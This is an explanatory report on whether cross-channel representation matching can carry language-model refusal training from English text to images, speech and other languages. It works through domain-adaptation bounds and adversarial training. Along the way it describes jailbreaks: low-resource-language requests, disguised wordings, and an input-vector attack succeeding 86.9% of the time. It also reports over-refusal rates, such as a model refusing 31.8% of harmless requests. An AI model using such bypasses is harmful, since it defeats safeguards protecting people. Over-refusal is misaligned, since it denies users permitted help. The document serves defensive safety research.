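# Can modality-invariant representations carry safety training across input channels?

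## Refusal training and the inputs it has not seen

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. Because it has learned from an enormous body of text, it can produce instructions for making weapons or drugs. Developers therefore train it further to refuse harmful requests and answer the others. Most of the examples in this training are written text, mostly in English. The same models also accept photographs, video, recorded speech and many other languages, for which developers have far fewer examples of what to refuse.

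In this report, a channel is a kind of input, either a modality (text, image, video, speech) or a language. One idea for carrying refusal from one channel to another is to make the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes between input and answer, similar in both. If a spoken request and its written version produce the same vectors, the model will treat them the same way. Weaker kinds of similarity don't guarantee this. Researchers in domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that studies how a classifier trained on one population performs on another, have learned a good deal about when they are enough.

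### How a model learns to refuse

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's traditional approach as a binary decision about the prompt, in which the model should comply fully if the prompt is safe and decline if it is unsafe. Training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses. For OpenAI's o1 and o3, a model with the written safety policy in its prompt wrote those responses. The developers then deleted the policy from the prompt, so that the model in training had to learn to reason from the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

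Another common method skips the separate grader. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, built a dataset for it in 12 European languages. Each item has a harmful question, a "chosen" answer that refuses and a "rejected" answer that complies. Training makes the model more likely to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove refusals. The larger version, with 70 billion parameters, answered 68% of the harmful test questions, averaged over the 12 languages. (This share is the harmful-compliance rate, often called the attack success rate.) Training on English examples alone reduced the rate to 5.1%, and training on examples in all 12 languages reduced it to 0.5%. The gap was much wider in Slovenian, at 19.8% against 1.5%.

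So refusal learned in English transferred largely, but not completely, to these languages. It is hard to say how much of the remaining improvement came from the added languages, because the 12-language set was also 12 times as large. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the opposite order, with 2.5% after training on English alone and 3.5% after training on all 12 languages.

### Why the examples are mostly English text

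*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets for language-model safety and found that 113 (78.5%) were exclusively in English. Most of the 144 are just for testing models, and only six consist of model conversations written for training. The count excludes private data held by companies. Even datasets that include other languages can have gaps. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

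Part of the reason is cost. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) point out in *How I Aligned Your Model* that native speakers for such sensitive work are expensive and slow to recruit, and that human testers rarely cover small languages at scale. Machine translation is cheap but leaves out local references. Having a language model write or translate the harmful prompts often fails because the model refuses.

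The shortage is worse for images and video. According to D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, unsafe multimodal examples are substantially harder to collect than unsafe text, so models that accept images typically inherit their safety from the text model inside them, with little additional safety training.

### How pictures, speech and languages reach the same layers

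That inheritance is possible because of how developers build these models. The core is a transformer, a stack of a few dozen layers that each update every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A lookup table gives each text token its starting vector. An image first goes through an encoder, a separate network that turns patches of the image into vectors describing what they show, and then through a projector, a small network that converts those vectors to the size the language model uses. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the Qwen 2.5 VL models place the resulting patch vectors in the language model's context like any other token embeddings. Images and text then pass through the same layers.

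Designs differ in how they pass visual features to the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and a model that also feeds features from several depths of the encoder directly into corresponding layers of the language model. Models process speech in much the same way as images. In the smaller Gemma 4 models, a 305-million-parameter audio encoder processes sound in 40-millisecond chunks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

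The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoders. A single linear projection turns each 40-millisecond chunk of audio (640 numbers) into a token vector, and another does the same for each image patch of 48 by 48 pixels. To find out where the model does the work of an encoder, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, fed it 1,000 recordings several times, each time with different text or a different image, and compared the vectors of the audio tokens layer by layer. The accompanying material made hardly any difference up to layer 12 of 48, but after that the vectors drifted apart. The early layers were therefore doing the encoder's work. This invariance to context leaves open whether the representations are also invariant across channels, that is, whether the vector for a spoken word resembles the vector for the same word in writing.

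Different languages need no encoder, since they all enter the model as text tokens and use every layer. There is evidence that their representations also converge within the model. Harwath and colleagues cite a finding that multilingual models pass through an English-like concept space in their middle layers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several other findings that English acts as an implicit pivot.

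### Refusal as a classification problem

To define transfer precisely, we split the model in two at a chosen layer. Let X be an input from any channel. The first part, g, consists of everything up to that layer, including any encoder and projector, and produces the representation Z = g(X). The second part, h, consists of the remaining layers, and we count its output as 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies. A labelling function f gives the correct decision, with f(X) = 1 if the model should refuse X and 0 otherwise. Any layer can be chosen for the split, but the choice matters because two channels may look quite different at layer 5 and similar at layer 25.

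The source is the channel in which developers trained refusal, and the target is the channel to which it should transfer. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives a medical example of the same problem. A hospital trains a system on scans that radiologists have annotated (the source), then buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different and have no annotations (the target).

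In either channel the error is the probability that decision and label disagree, and it has two parts:

error = P(h(Z) ≠ f(X)) = P(harmful) × P(comply | harmful) + P(harmless) × P(refuse | harmless)

The formula gives the source error or the target error, depending on which channel the requests come from. Its first term contains the harmful-compliance rate, and its second contains the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A single error figure can hide which rate is high. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models in 60 languages on harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Olmo-3.1-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, complied with 13.7% and refused 4.6%. If half of all requests were harmful, GPT-OSS would have an error of about 16% and Olmo about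 9%, although most people worried about misuse would prefer GPT-OSS.

Three distributions of Z come up again and again in the theory. The marginal distribution, P(Z), describes the representations of all requests in a channel taken together. The class-conditional distributions, P(Z | harmful) and P(Z | harmless), describe the two groups separately. They are related by

P(Z) = P(harmful) × P(Z | harmful) + P(harmless) × P(Z | harmless)

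A representation is invariant if its marginal distribution is the same in the source and target channels. Training a model towards this, called marginal matching, is attractive in practice because it needs no labels in the target channel, only a supply of ordinary images or recordings. Class-conditional matching aligns the distributions of harmful inputs across the two channels, and does the same for harmless inputs, so it requires knowing which target inputs are harmful. Marginal matching does not imply class-conditional matching, because different pairs of harmful and harmless distributions can combine into the same overall distribution.

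### The refusal direction

Researchers can look at Z directly and ask what in it goes with refusal. Arditi and colleagues gave a simple answer in 2024. Take the average internal state on requests that the model should refuse, subtract the average on requests it should answer, and the result is a vector, the refusal direction:

r = mean of Z over harmful requests − mean of Z over harmless requests

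Removing this one direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal of harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues use the same method with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts per language. They compute candidate vectors at every layer, at the last tokens before the answer, and keep the one whose removal reduces refusal most. They also discard harmful prompts that the model showed no tendency to refuse, so that the vector reflects refusal as well as content.

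Consider an invented example with two-dimensional representations. Two harmful written requests lie at (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two harmless ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so the difference r is (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To find how far a point lies along this direction, multiply the matching coordinates and add the results. The harmful requests score 6.4 and 9.2, and the harmless ones score 3.0 and 2.6. A rule that refuses everything above 5.3, halfway between the scores of the two averages, classifies all four correctly. If the encoder places a photograph of a harmful request at (5, 1), the photograph scores 3.8 and the rule lets it through. A harmless photograph at (6, 4) scores 6.8, and the rule refuses it. Both errors occur with r and the threshold unchanged, because the encoder places the photographs in positions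 that the written requests did not occupy.

Removing the direction from the request at (4, 5) means subtracting 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.16, −0.12), a point with a score of zero. In real models, the same calculation involves thousands of dimensions, and the later layers may use a more complicated rule than a threshold.

Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that whole cones of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Steering a model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The difference of means is best treated as a useful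 summary of a larger mechanism.

### Three places where refusal can fail

When a model receives a harmful request, it has to identify the request, detect that it is harmful, and refuse it. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work.

*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports failures of the first step. Models gave less relevant answers in languages with little training text because they were less able to follow instructions in those languages. An unreadable photograph or a badly recognised accent could have the same effect. The obvious fix is to make the model better at reading the input channel, but this may also make its harmful answers more useful.

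The best evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues. They found that internal states at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model goes on to answer it. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, the states cluster by whether the model will refuse. The researchers then added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Shifting the internal states for a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same shift produced refusals without the added question. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact.

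*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced moral judgment and refusal back through the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. The representations the model uses to tell right from wrong formed during pretraining and survived later training almost unchanged apart from one rotation. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest forerunner in the pretrained model, where 1 would mean the same direction. In experiments that swapped parts of the internal state between matched requests, refusal responded to a narrow harm signal and hardly at all to the broader moral content. That causal result rests on OLMo-3 alone, and a smaller check on Llama pointed the other way. If it holds more widely, a model may represent the scene in a photograph as wrong and still not refuse,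 because the signal that refusal depends on is missing.

Compliance rates alone cannot be used to distinguish these failures. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Their analysis of the internal states suggests that the second step failed, since harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated in several languages other than English. No choice of h can recover the distinction if Z no longer contains it. If Z does contain it but h ignores it, matching the representations more closely may not help.

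### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Actual models can respond in more than two ways. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It answered the one that read like a dry engineering exercise and refused the one whose wording sounded more sinister. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the safety of the answer instead of the request. The model can answer directly, give a general answer without usable detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives, and its training reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. A full answer to a dangerous question gets no reward because its safety score is zero, and a curt refusal gets little. A function f(X) that takes only the values 0 and 1 can't describe correct behaviour under this scheme. We could still label each answer by whether it broke the policy, but that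 would treat giving too much detail about a picture and ignoring its content altogether as the same error.

People also disagree about the labels. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts who were native or fluent speakers check their data. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they still considered a softened request harmful. Some of the refusals counted in GPT-OSS's 31.8% over-refusal rate may therefore be defensible.

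Disagreement over the right decision is a worse problem for transfer between channels when it depends on the channel. A word can be an ordinary term in one language community and a slur in another, so the right decision about a request that contains it differs between source and target. The better a model matches the two representations, the more likely it is to treat both requests alike and get one of them wrong.

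## The bound behind matching representations, and training for invariance

The case for marginal matching rests on a theorem from domain adaptation, which bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, the distance between the two distributions of representations, and a leftover term. Developers can use unlabelled photographs or recordings to estimate the distance, and can train a model to reduce it. They cannot estimate the leftover term without labels in the target channel, and most of the problems with matching come from that term.

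### Measuring the distance between two channels

Let P_S and P_T be the distributions of Z in the source and the target. Choose a class of classifiers, each of which marks out a set of representations. The divergence is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any of these sets:

d(P_S, P_T) = max over sets A in the class of |P_S(A) − P_T(A)|

If a classifier in the class marks 30% of written requests and 45% of photographs, the divergence is at least 0.15. The divergence is 1 if a classifier in the class separates the two channels completely.

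The divergence depends heavily on the class of classifiers used to measure it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that it is zero for any pair of distributions if the class contains only the two constant classifiers, but zero only for identical distributions if the class can pick out any set.

The definition above leaves out a factor of 2 that appears in much of the literature. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define the divergence as twice this quantity and then halve it in their bound. Zhao and colleagues drop the 2 from the definition but keep the factor of 1/2 when they quote the older bound, so their divergence term is half as large as the proof supports.

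Let H be the set of refusal rules that the later layers could carry out. The divergence in the bound must be measured over a class that includes every set of representations on which two rules in H disagree. If every rule in H is a threshold on the refusal direction, two rules disagree on the interval between their thresholds, so the class must include intervals. Suppose all written requests score 0, while half the photographs score −1 and half score +1. The fractions of written requests and photographs above any single threshold differ by at most 0.5, but the fractions between −0.5 and 0.5 differ by 1.

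### The bound and its proof

The probability that rules a and b disagree on a request is e_S(a, b) in the source and e_T(a, b) in the target. The labelling function f_S maps a representation z to the right decision for a source request, and f_T does the same for target requests. (If g gives harmful and harmless requests the same z, the label is the fraction of them that are harmful, and e is the average absolute difference between a and b.) The source error of h is e_S(h, f_S), and its target error is e_T(h, f_T).

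Let h* be the rule in H with the lowest joint error, meaning source error plus target error, and let λ* be that joint error. Ben-David and colleagues proved that for every h in H

target error ≤ source error + d + λ*

The proof uses the triangle inequality, e(a, b) ≤ e(a, c) + e(c, b). For yes-or-no rules this is easy to see: whenever a and b disagree, c must disagree with at least one of them. Start in the target and go by way of h*:

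e_T(h, f_T) ≤ e_T(h, h*) + e_T(h*, f_T)

The requests on which h and h* disagree form a disagreement set, so its probability can change by at most d between channels:

e_T(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h, h*) + d

In the source, apply the triangle inequality again, this time by way of f_S:

e_S(h, h*) ≤ e_S(h, f_S) + e_S(h*, f_S)

Substituting each line into the one before gives the source error of h, plus d, plus the two errors of h*, which add up to λ*.

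λ* is large when no single rule works in both channels. Words that are slurs in one language community and ordinary terms in another have this effect. If 4% of requests in each channel contain them, and the model represents both uses identically, λ* is at least 0.04. The value also depends on g. Training that brings the two distributions together can raise λ* as it lowers d, and Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which perfect matching takes λ* from 0 to 1.

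Measuring λ* requires labelled target requests. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks most of the bounds it reviews as containing a term of this kind that cannot be estimated from data. It also lists several impossibility results for learners whose only target data is unlabelled, including one from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010).

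Even d is hard to pin down to the standard of a formal guarantee. The full theorem uses a divergence estimated from m unlabelled requests per channel, and adds a term for sampling error:

4 × √((2v × log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its rules are, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. Linear rules on vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, have a VC dimension of 4,097. With a million requests from each channel and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 1.4, so the bound tells us nothing about an error that cannot exceed 1. With a hundred million requests from each channel, the term is still about 0.16. The bound is therefore more useful for deciding what training should aim for than for guaranteeing the error of any actual model.

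### Replacing λ* with the distance between labelling functions

The 2019 bound of Zhao and colleagues has a leftover term that is easier to interpret:

target error ≤ source error + d + min{e_S(f_S, f_T), e_T(f_S, f_T)}

The last term is the labelling distance, the probability that the two labelling functions disagree, computed in whichever channel gives the smaller value. The proof is shorter than the previous one because it goes by way of f_S and needs no h*:

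e_T(h, f_T) ≤ e_T(h, f_S) + e_T(f_S, f_T) ≤ e_S(h, f_S) + d + e_T(f_S, f_T)

Comparing the hypothesis with f_T on the source distribution gives the version of the bound with e_S(f_S, f_T). An early theorem in the paper by Ben-David and colleagues already had a similar term, along with a stricter divergence measure that covers every possible set.

The step that introduces d compares how often h and a labelling function disagree in the two channels, so the class that defines d has to include those disagreements. The proof assumes the labelling functions belong to the class, but the theorem as stated allows any class, and without that assumption the bound can fail. Suppose H contains only "always comply" and "always refuse", every source request is harmless, every target request is harmful, and the labelling functions agree everywhere. The divergence for this class and the labelling distance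 are then both zero, but "always comply" has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The older bound still holds in this case because λ* is 1.

When the class includes both labelling functions, λ* is at most the labelling distance. The rule f_S makes no errors in the source and errs in the target only where f_S and f_T differ, so its joint error is e_T(f_S, f_T). The same argument works for f_T. The older bound is therefore at least as tight for the same class. The advantage of the newer bound is that its last term describes something concrete.

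It also gives a clear condition for success. When the labelling distance is zero, the bound reduces to

target error ≤ source error + d

and if matching brings d to zero as well, the target error is no larger than the source error. Here matching is enough.

The condition concerns representations, not policy. Even if a developer applies one policy to every channel, so that a photographed request for bomb-making instructions and a typed one both deserve refusal, the labelling distance can be large if g puts harmless photographs where harmful text lies. Researchers call this difference in labelling conditional shift, and it can occur even when divergence is low.

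### Training a network to hide the channel

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) turned the bound into a training method. The method aims to learn a representation from which a classifier can predict the label but not which population the input came from. For refusal, the source data would be written requests labelled with the correct decision, and the target data would be unlabelled photographs or recordings.

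The method has three parts: the layers g, which produce Z; the layers h, which output the decision; and a discriminator k, an extra classifier that estimates from Z the probability that it came from the target.

The task loss trains the decision on source requests. For each request it is the negative logarithm of the probability that h gives to the correct decision. A probability of 0.9 for refusing a harmful request costs 0.11, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. The discriminator's loss has the same form, except that the correct answer is the channel and the requests come from both. The two losses combine into one objective:

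min over g and h, max over k, of: task loss(g, h) − w × discriminator loss(g, k)

The weight w sets how much matching the channels counts relative to task accuracy. Maximising over k makes the discriminator as accurate as possible. Minimising over g favours representations that give the discriminator a high loss, because that loss has a minus sign in the objective. The task loss is essential because without it g could send every request to the same vector, which would match the channels perfectly but leave h unable to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

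In practice, a gradient reversal layer between g and k implements the minus sign. The layer leaves activations unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies gradients, which show how each weight affects the loss, by −1 on the backward pass. A single ordinary training step can then improve the discriminator while making the channel harder to identify from g's output. Suppose that for one weight in g the task loss has a gradient of 0.3 and the discriminator loss a gradient of 0.5, with w = 0.4. Without reversal, the total would be 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and training would make the channels easier to tell apart. With reversal, it is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer in a version that multiplied the gradient by −w directly. After training, developers discard k and use g and h in both channels.

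Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method on two interlocking crescents of points, with 150 labelled points in each. The target was a fresh sample of the same crescents, rotated by 35° and without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source well but made mistakes on the rotated points. The adversarially trained network classified all the points in both samples correctly. A rotation this small presumably leaves each crescent closest to its own counterpart, so matching pairs them correctly, but the objective doesn't enforce this. The method also improved on earlier results in classifying images and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. It has known failures too, such as the transfer from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, which Zhao and colleagues cite.

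The discriminator also provides an estimate of the divergence. Give it equal numbers of requests from each channel, and let A be the set of representations that it assigns to the target. Its accuracy is

accuracy = ½ × P_T(A) + ½ × (1 − P_S(A))

so P_T(A) − P_S(A) = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a divergence of 0, 55% to 0.10, and 100% to 1.

This estimate can understate the divergence. Apart from sampling error, a discriminator that reaches 55% accuracy shows that the divergence is at least 0.10, but another with more capacity or longer training might reach 80%. Bounding the target error requires an upper bound on d, and a discriminator that fails to tell the channels apart gives only a lower bound. Ganin and colleagues therefore note that the theory requires the discriminator's class to include every rule that the label predictor could implement. The bound proved above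 also requires the class to include the disagreements between those rules. A linear discriminator falls far short of this when h consists of twenty transformer layers.

### What researchers have tried on language models

There appears to be no published experiment that trains refusal in one channel and uses a domain discriminator to carry it into another. Several projects come close. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) tries to carry refusal from text to images while the model is learning to read images, without any safety training on images. It retrieves the closest text for each training image, which provides a pairing between channels that marginal matching lacks. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) looks for layers whose representations are already similar across languages and modalities, rather than training them to match, and trains a separate classifier of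 harmful prompts there. The classifier averaged 86% accuracy over 53 natural languages and 73% over 20 ciphers. *ARREST* (2026) uses adversarial training on internal states to correct unsafe and untruthful behaviour, not to hide the channel. One stated limitation is that it depends on the quality and coverage of its adversarial training data.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence on gradient reversal itself. Its method, LIRA, changes how a model represents a malicious instruction, so that the later layers receive something close to the representation of a nearby instruction that they handle safely. For example, a request to build a bomb, disguised by swapping letters for digits, should have a representation similar to that of the plain request, which the model refuses.

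One version of LIRA removes unwanted knowledge, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The researchers first train a classifier on the model's representations to distinguish instructions about the unwanted subject from ordinary ones. They then freeze the classifier and train the first two-thirds of the model's layers until it no longer detects the unwanted instructions. Then they train the classifier again and repeat the cycle. Easley and Farquhar report that alternating these phases worked better than gradient reversal, which trains the classifier and the layers simultaneously.

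They suggest that this is because the classifier's loss is small when it recognises a representation easily, so the gradient that passes back is small too, even though such representations most need to change. With the usual loss, the gradient at the classifier's output is 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. The gradient is 0.01 for a representation recognised with p = 0.99, and 0.5 for one on the boundary, where p = 0.5.

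This may not be the whole explanation. The loss they give for the alternating method is the classifier's probability itself, and its gradient at the same point is just as small, at p × (1 − p), or 0.0099 when p is 0.99. Ganin and colleagues had already mentioned a possible remedy from work on generative networks, replacing the reversed gradient with the gradient of a better-behaved loss. For example, training g to make the discriminator give the wrong answer produces a gradient of 0.99 in the same case. The remark about reversal is also given without figures and concerns two kinds of subject matter in text. It is a reason to try alternating phases in a cross-channel experiment, but it provides little evidence about whether such an experiment would succeed.

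### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose that domain-adversarial training has gone well. A model has a source error of 0.02, a discriminator reaches 55% accuracy, and a sample of labelled photographs puts the labelling distance at 0.03. Treating the discriminator's estimate as the true divergence, the 2019 bound gives

target error ≤ 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15

A bound of 0.15 on target error guarantees that the model decides correctly on at least 85% of photographed requests, but it doesn't guarantee that the model refuses any of the harmful ones. If 5% of the requests are harmful, a model that never refuses has a target error of only 0.05. A model that complies with every harmful request and also refuses about one in ten harmless ones still has a target error below 0.15.

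The general relation follows from the formula for the error. Harmful requests that the model answers are only part of its mistakes, so

harmful-compliance rate ≤ target error / P(harmful)

Here the right-hand side is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, which does not restrict a rate that cannot exceed 1. Holding harmful compliance to 10% in this way requires a target error of at most 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the three terms must add up to no more than 0.005. The table shows how close the matching would have to be even if the source error and the labelling distance were both zero.

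| Share of requests that are harmful | Target error needed to guarantee 10% harmful compliance | Highest discriminator accuracy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 50.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 50.005% |

Telling an accuracy of 50.25% from pure chance takes a test set of roughly 160,000 requests. At 0.1% it takes hundreds of millions.

The source error has the same weakness. If harmful requests also make up 5% of the source, a model with a source error of 0.02 could still answer 40% of them.

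A developer with labelled target requests can do much better by looking at the harmful ones alone. All of them deserve refusal in both channels, so the labelling distance disappears, and

target compliance ≤ source compliance + d between the two distributions of harmful requests

If the model complies with 2% of harmful text requests and the divergence between harmful text and harmful photographs is 0.05, it would answer at most 7% of harmful photographs, however rare they are. A similar inequality for harmless requests limits over-refusal. These two bounds are the argument for class-conditional matching, even though it requires labels.

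### Attackers, other token positions and inherited mistakes

These inequalities all concern averages over a fixed distribution of requests. If one photograph in 10,000 has a peculiar layout that always defeats refusal, these photographs add at most 0.0001 to the target error and can hardly affect the divergence. But an attacker who discovers the layout will send only photographs that use it, and will succeed every time.

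In Easley and Farquhar's tests on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, attacks from a standard test suite obtained harmful answers at most about 4% of the time. An attack with full control over the model's input vectors, which it adjusted by gradient descent, succeeded 86.9% of the time. The test set-ups differ, so the ratio between these rates means little, but matching average distributions is no defence against this kind of search. Easley and Farquhar had to include the search in training. In their adversarial version of LIRA, the early layers are trained to find new representations that produce harmful answers, and the middle layers are trained to neutralise them. This reduced the attack's success rate to 9.6%, but the model also refused 3.1% of benign requests, up from none, and lost 5.9 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

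Another limit is that the bound assumes the decision depends on the request only through Z. Many studies of refusal examine a single vector, the state of the last token before the answer at one chosen layer. Matching that vector across channels isn't enough for the bound to apply, because the next layer also draws on the earlier tokens, which still include the image patches or audio chunks.

So a photograph and its written equivalent could have identical last-token states at layer 20 but quite different ones at layer 21, because layer 21 attends to the image patches. A discriminator given only the last-token state at layer 20 would have 50% accuracy, which would wrongly suggest perfect invariance. The problem continues during generation, because each new token of the answer attends to the request again.

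For the bound to apply, Z has to include everything that the later layers can use. For a request of 1,000 tokens, with a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, Z contains about four million numbers, and the discriminator has to handle all of them. The classifier in LIRA is a step in this direction, since it is a transformer that reads the representations of the instruction. Alternatively, researchers could show that the positions left out of Z do not affect refusal after the chosen layer. They could swap the states at those positions between a photograph and its written equivalent and check that the decision stays the same.

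Finally, successful transfer includes the source rule's mistakes. If the representations have exactly the same distribution and the labelling functions agree, the bound holds in both directions, and the target error equals the source error. A disguised wording that gets past refusal in text will then also work when read aloud, if the spoken version produces the same representation. Over-refusal also transfers, so GPT-OSS-20B, which often over-refuses in text, would do so just as often in any new channel that it matched perfectly to text.

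## How matched distributions can exchange harmful and harmless inputs

A model can make no errors on the source channel and have exactly the same distribution of representations in both channels, yet get every decision on the target channel wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove this with an example in which each input is a single number.

### A counterexample on a line

Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The model should refuse source inputs above −1/2 and target inputs below 3/2. The rule "refuse between −1/2 and 3/2" is therefore correct for every input in both channels.

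Now let g add 1 to each source input and subtract 1 from each target input. The representations in both channels are then uniform between 0 and 1, so the match is perfect. But the harmful source inputs now lie above 1/2, and the harmful target inputs lie below it. The representation 0.7, for example, comes from a harmful source input (−0.3) and from a harmless target input (1.7). A rule that refuses at 0.7 is wrong in the target, and a rule that complies is wrong in the source. The same happens at every other point, so for every rule h

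source error + target error = 1

The rule that refuses above 1/2 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. Any change to a rule that lowers its source error raises its target error by the same amount.

Before the map, λ* was 0 because the interval rule made no mistakes in either channel, and the divergence was 1 because the channels did not overlap. After the map, λ* is 1 and the divergence is 0. For a rule with no source error, the older bound from the previous section is therefore 1 both before and after, and guarantees nothing in either case. Matching has only moved the 1 from the divergence, which developers can estimate without target labels, to λ*, which they can't. A discriminator doesn't help, because each representation is equally likely to come from either channel, so its accuracy stays at 50% regardless of its size or training time.

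If g sent each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1, the target error would be 0. The target representations would still be uniform between 0 and 1, but the harmful ones would lie above 1/2, as in the source. Both maps give zero source error and zero divergence, so domain-adversarial training does not favor either one.

### The same failure in refusal

In a hypothetical case, 5% of requests in each channel are harmful and another 5% are harmless medical questions. The encoder maps harmful photographs to the region containing medical text, and medical photographs to the region containing harmful text. Within each region, the two channels have the same distribution.

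| Region | Written requests | Photographs | Decision learned from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful (5%) | Harmless medical (5%) | Refuse |
| B | Harmless medical (5%) | Harmful (5%) | Comply |
| C | Other harmless (90%) | Other harmless (90%) | Comply |

The marginal distributions match exactly and the source error is 0. In the target, the model answers every harmful photograph and refuses every medical one, so the target error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The labelling distance and λ* are also 0.10, so both bounds hold with equality. Overall accuracy in the target is still 90%, which could look acceptable to a developer who checked only that figure.

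A more cautious rule could refuse everything in regions A and B. It would refuse all harmful requests in both channels, along with all medical questions, which are about 5.3% of the harmless requests. But the written examples label region B as harmless, so training on them pushes the model away from this rule.

### How large an exchange can stay hidden

Zhao and colleagues exchange the entire harmful and harmless classes. This goes unnoticed only because each class makes up half of the inputs. Suppose a share p of requests is harmful in both channels, and the two classes occupy separate regions. After a complete exchange, the region of harmful text contains a share p of the written requests and 1 − p of the photographs, so

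divergence = |1 − 2p|

With p = 5% the divergence is 0.90, and a good discriminator reaches 95% accuracy. Training would correct an exchange as obvious as this.

A partial exchange only needs a harmless group about as large as the harmful one. Such a group is easier to find when harmful requests are rare, since the harmless 95% of requests probably contains many groups of about 5%. The sizes needn't match exactly. If medical questions made up 7% of both channels instead of 5%, the exchange would produce a divergence of 0.02, and the best discriminator would be 51% accurate. Training would favour the correct arrangement, but only by this small margin. Training would instead favour the exchange if text were 5% harmful and 7% medical while photographs were 7% harmful and 5% medical, because only the exchange would match the marginals perfectly.

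### Which conditions are enough

One might hope that a better algorithm, or some further condition on the two channels, would rule out these cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues examine three conditions:

- Covariate shift: any given input has the same correct label in both channels, although the channels may contain different inputs.
- Small divergence, measured over the sets on which two rules in H disagree.
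- Small λ*: some rule in H has low error in both channels.

The learner gets labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs, as many as it likes, and may use them in any way.

Covariate shift and small divergence together do not guarantee low target error. For any hypothesis class H whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, and any ε > 0, there are a labelled source and an unlabelled target, with divergence at most ε, on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling function satisfies covariate shift and gives a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, this result applies to every class of finite VC dimension.

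Covariate shift and a small λ* together are not enough either. The theorem here requires that, on some subset of the inputs, the rules in H mark out more than two different sets, each contained in the next, as thresholds do. The conclusion is the same, except that λ* is at most ε instead of the divergence.

Small divergence and small λ* together are enough, by the bound in the previous section, and covariate shift adds nothing to them. (Redko and colleagues list this pair as insufficient in one summary, but this appears to be a numbering slip, since they state the theorems themselves correctly.)

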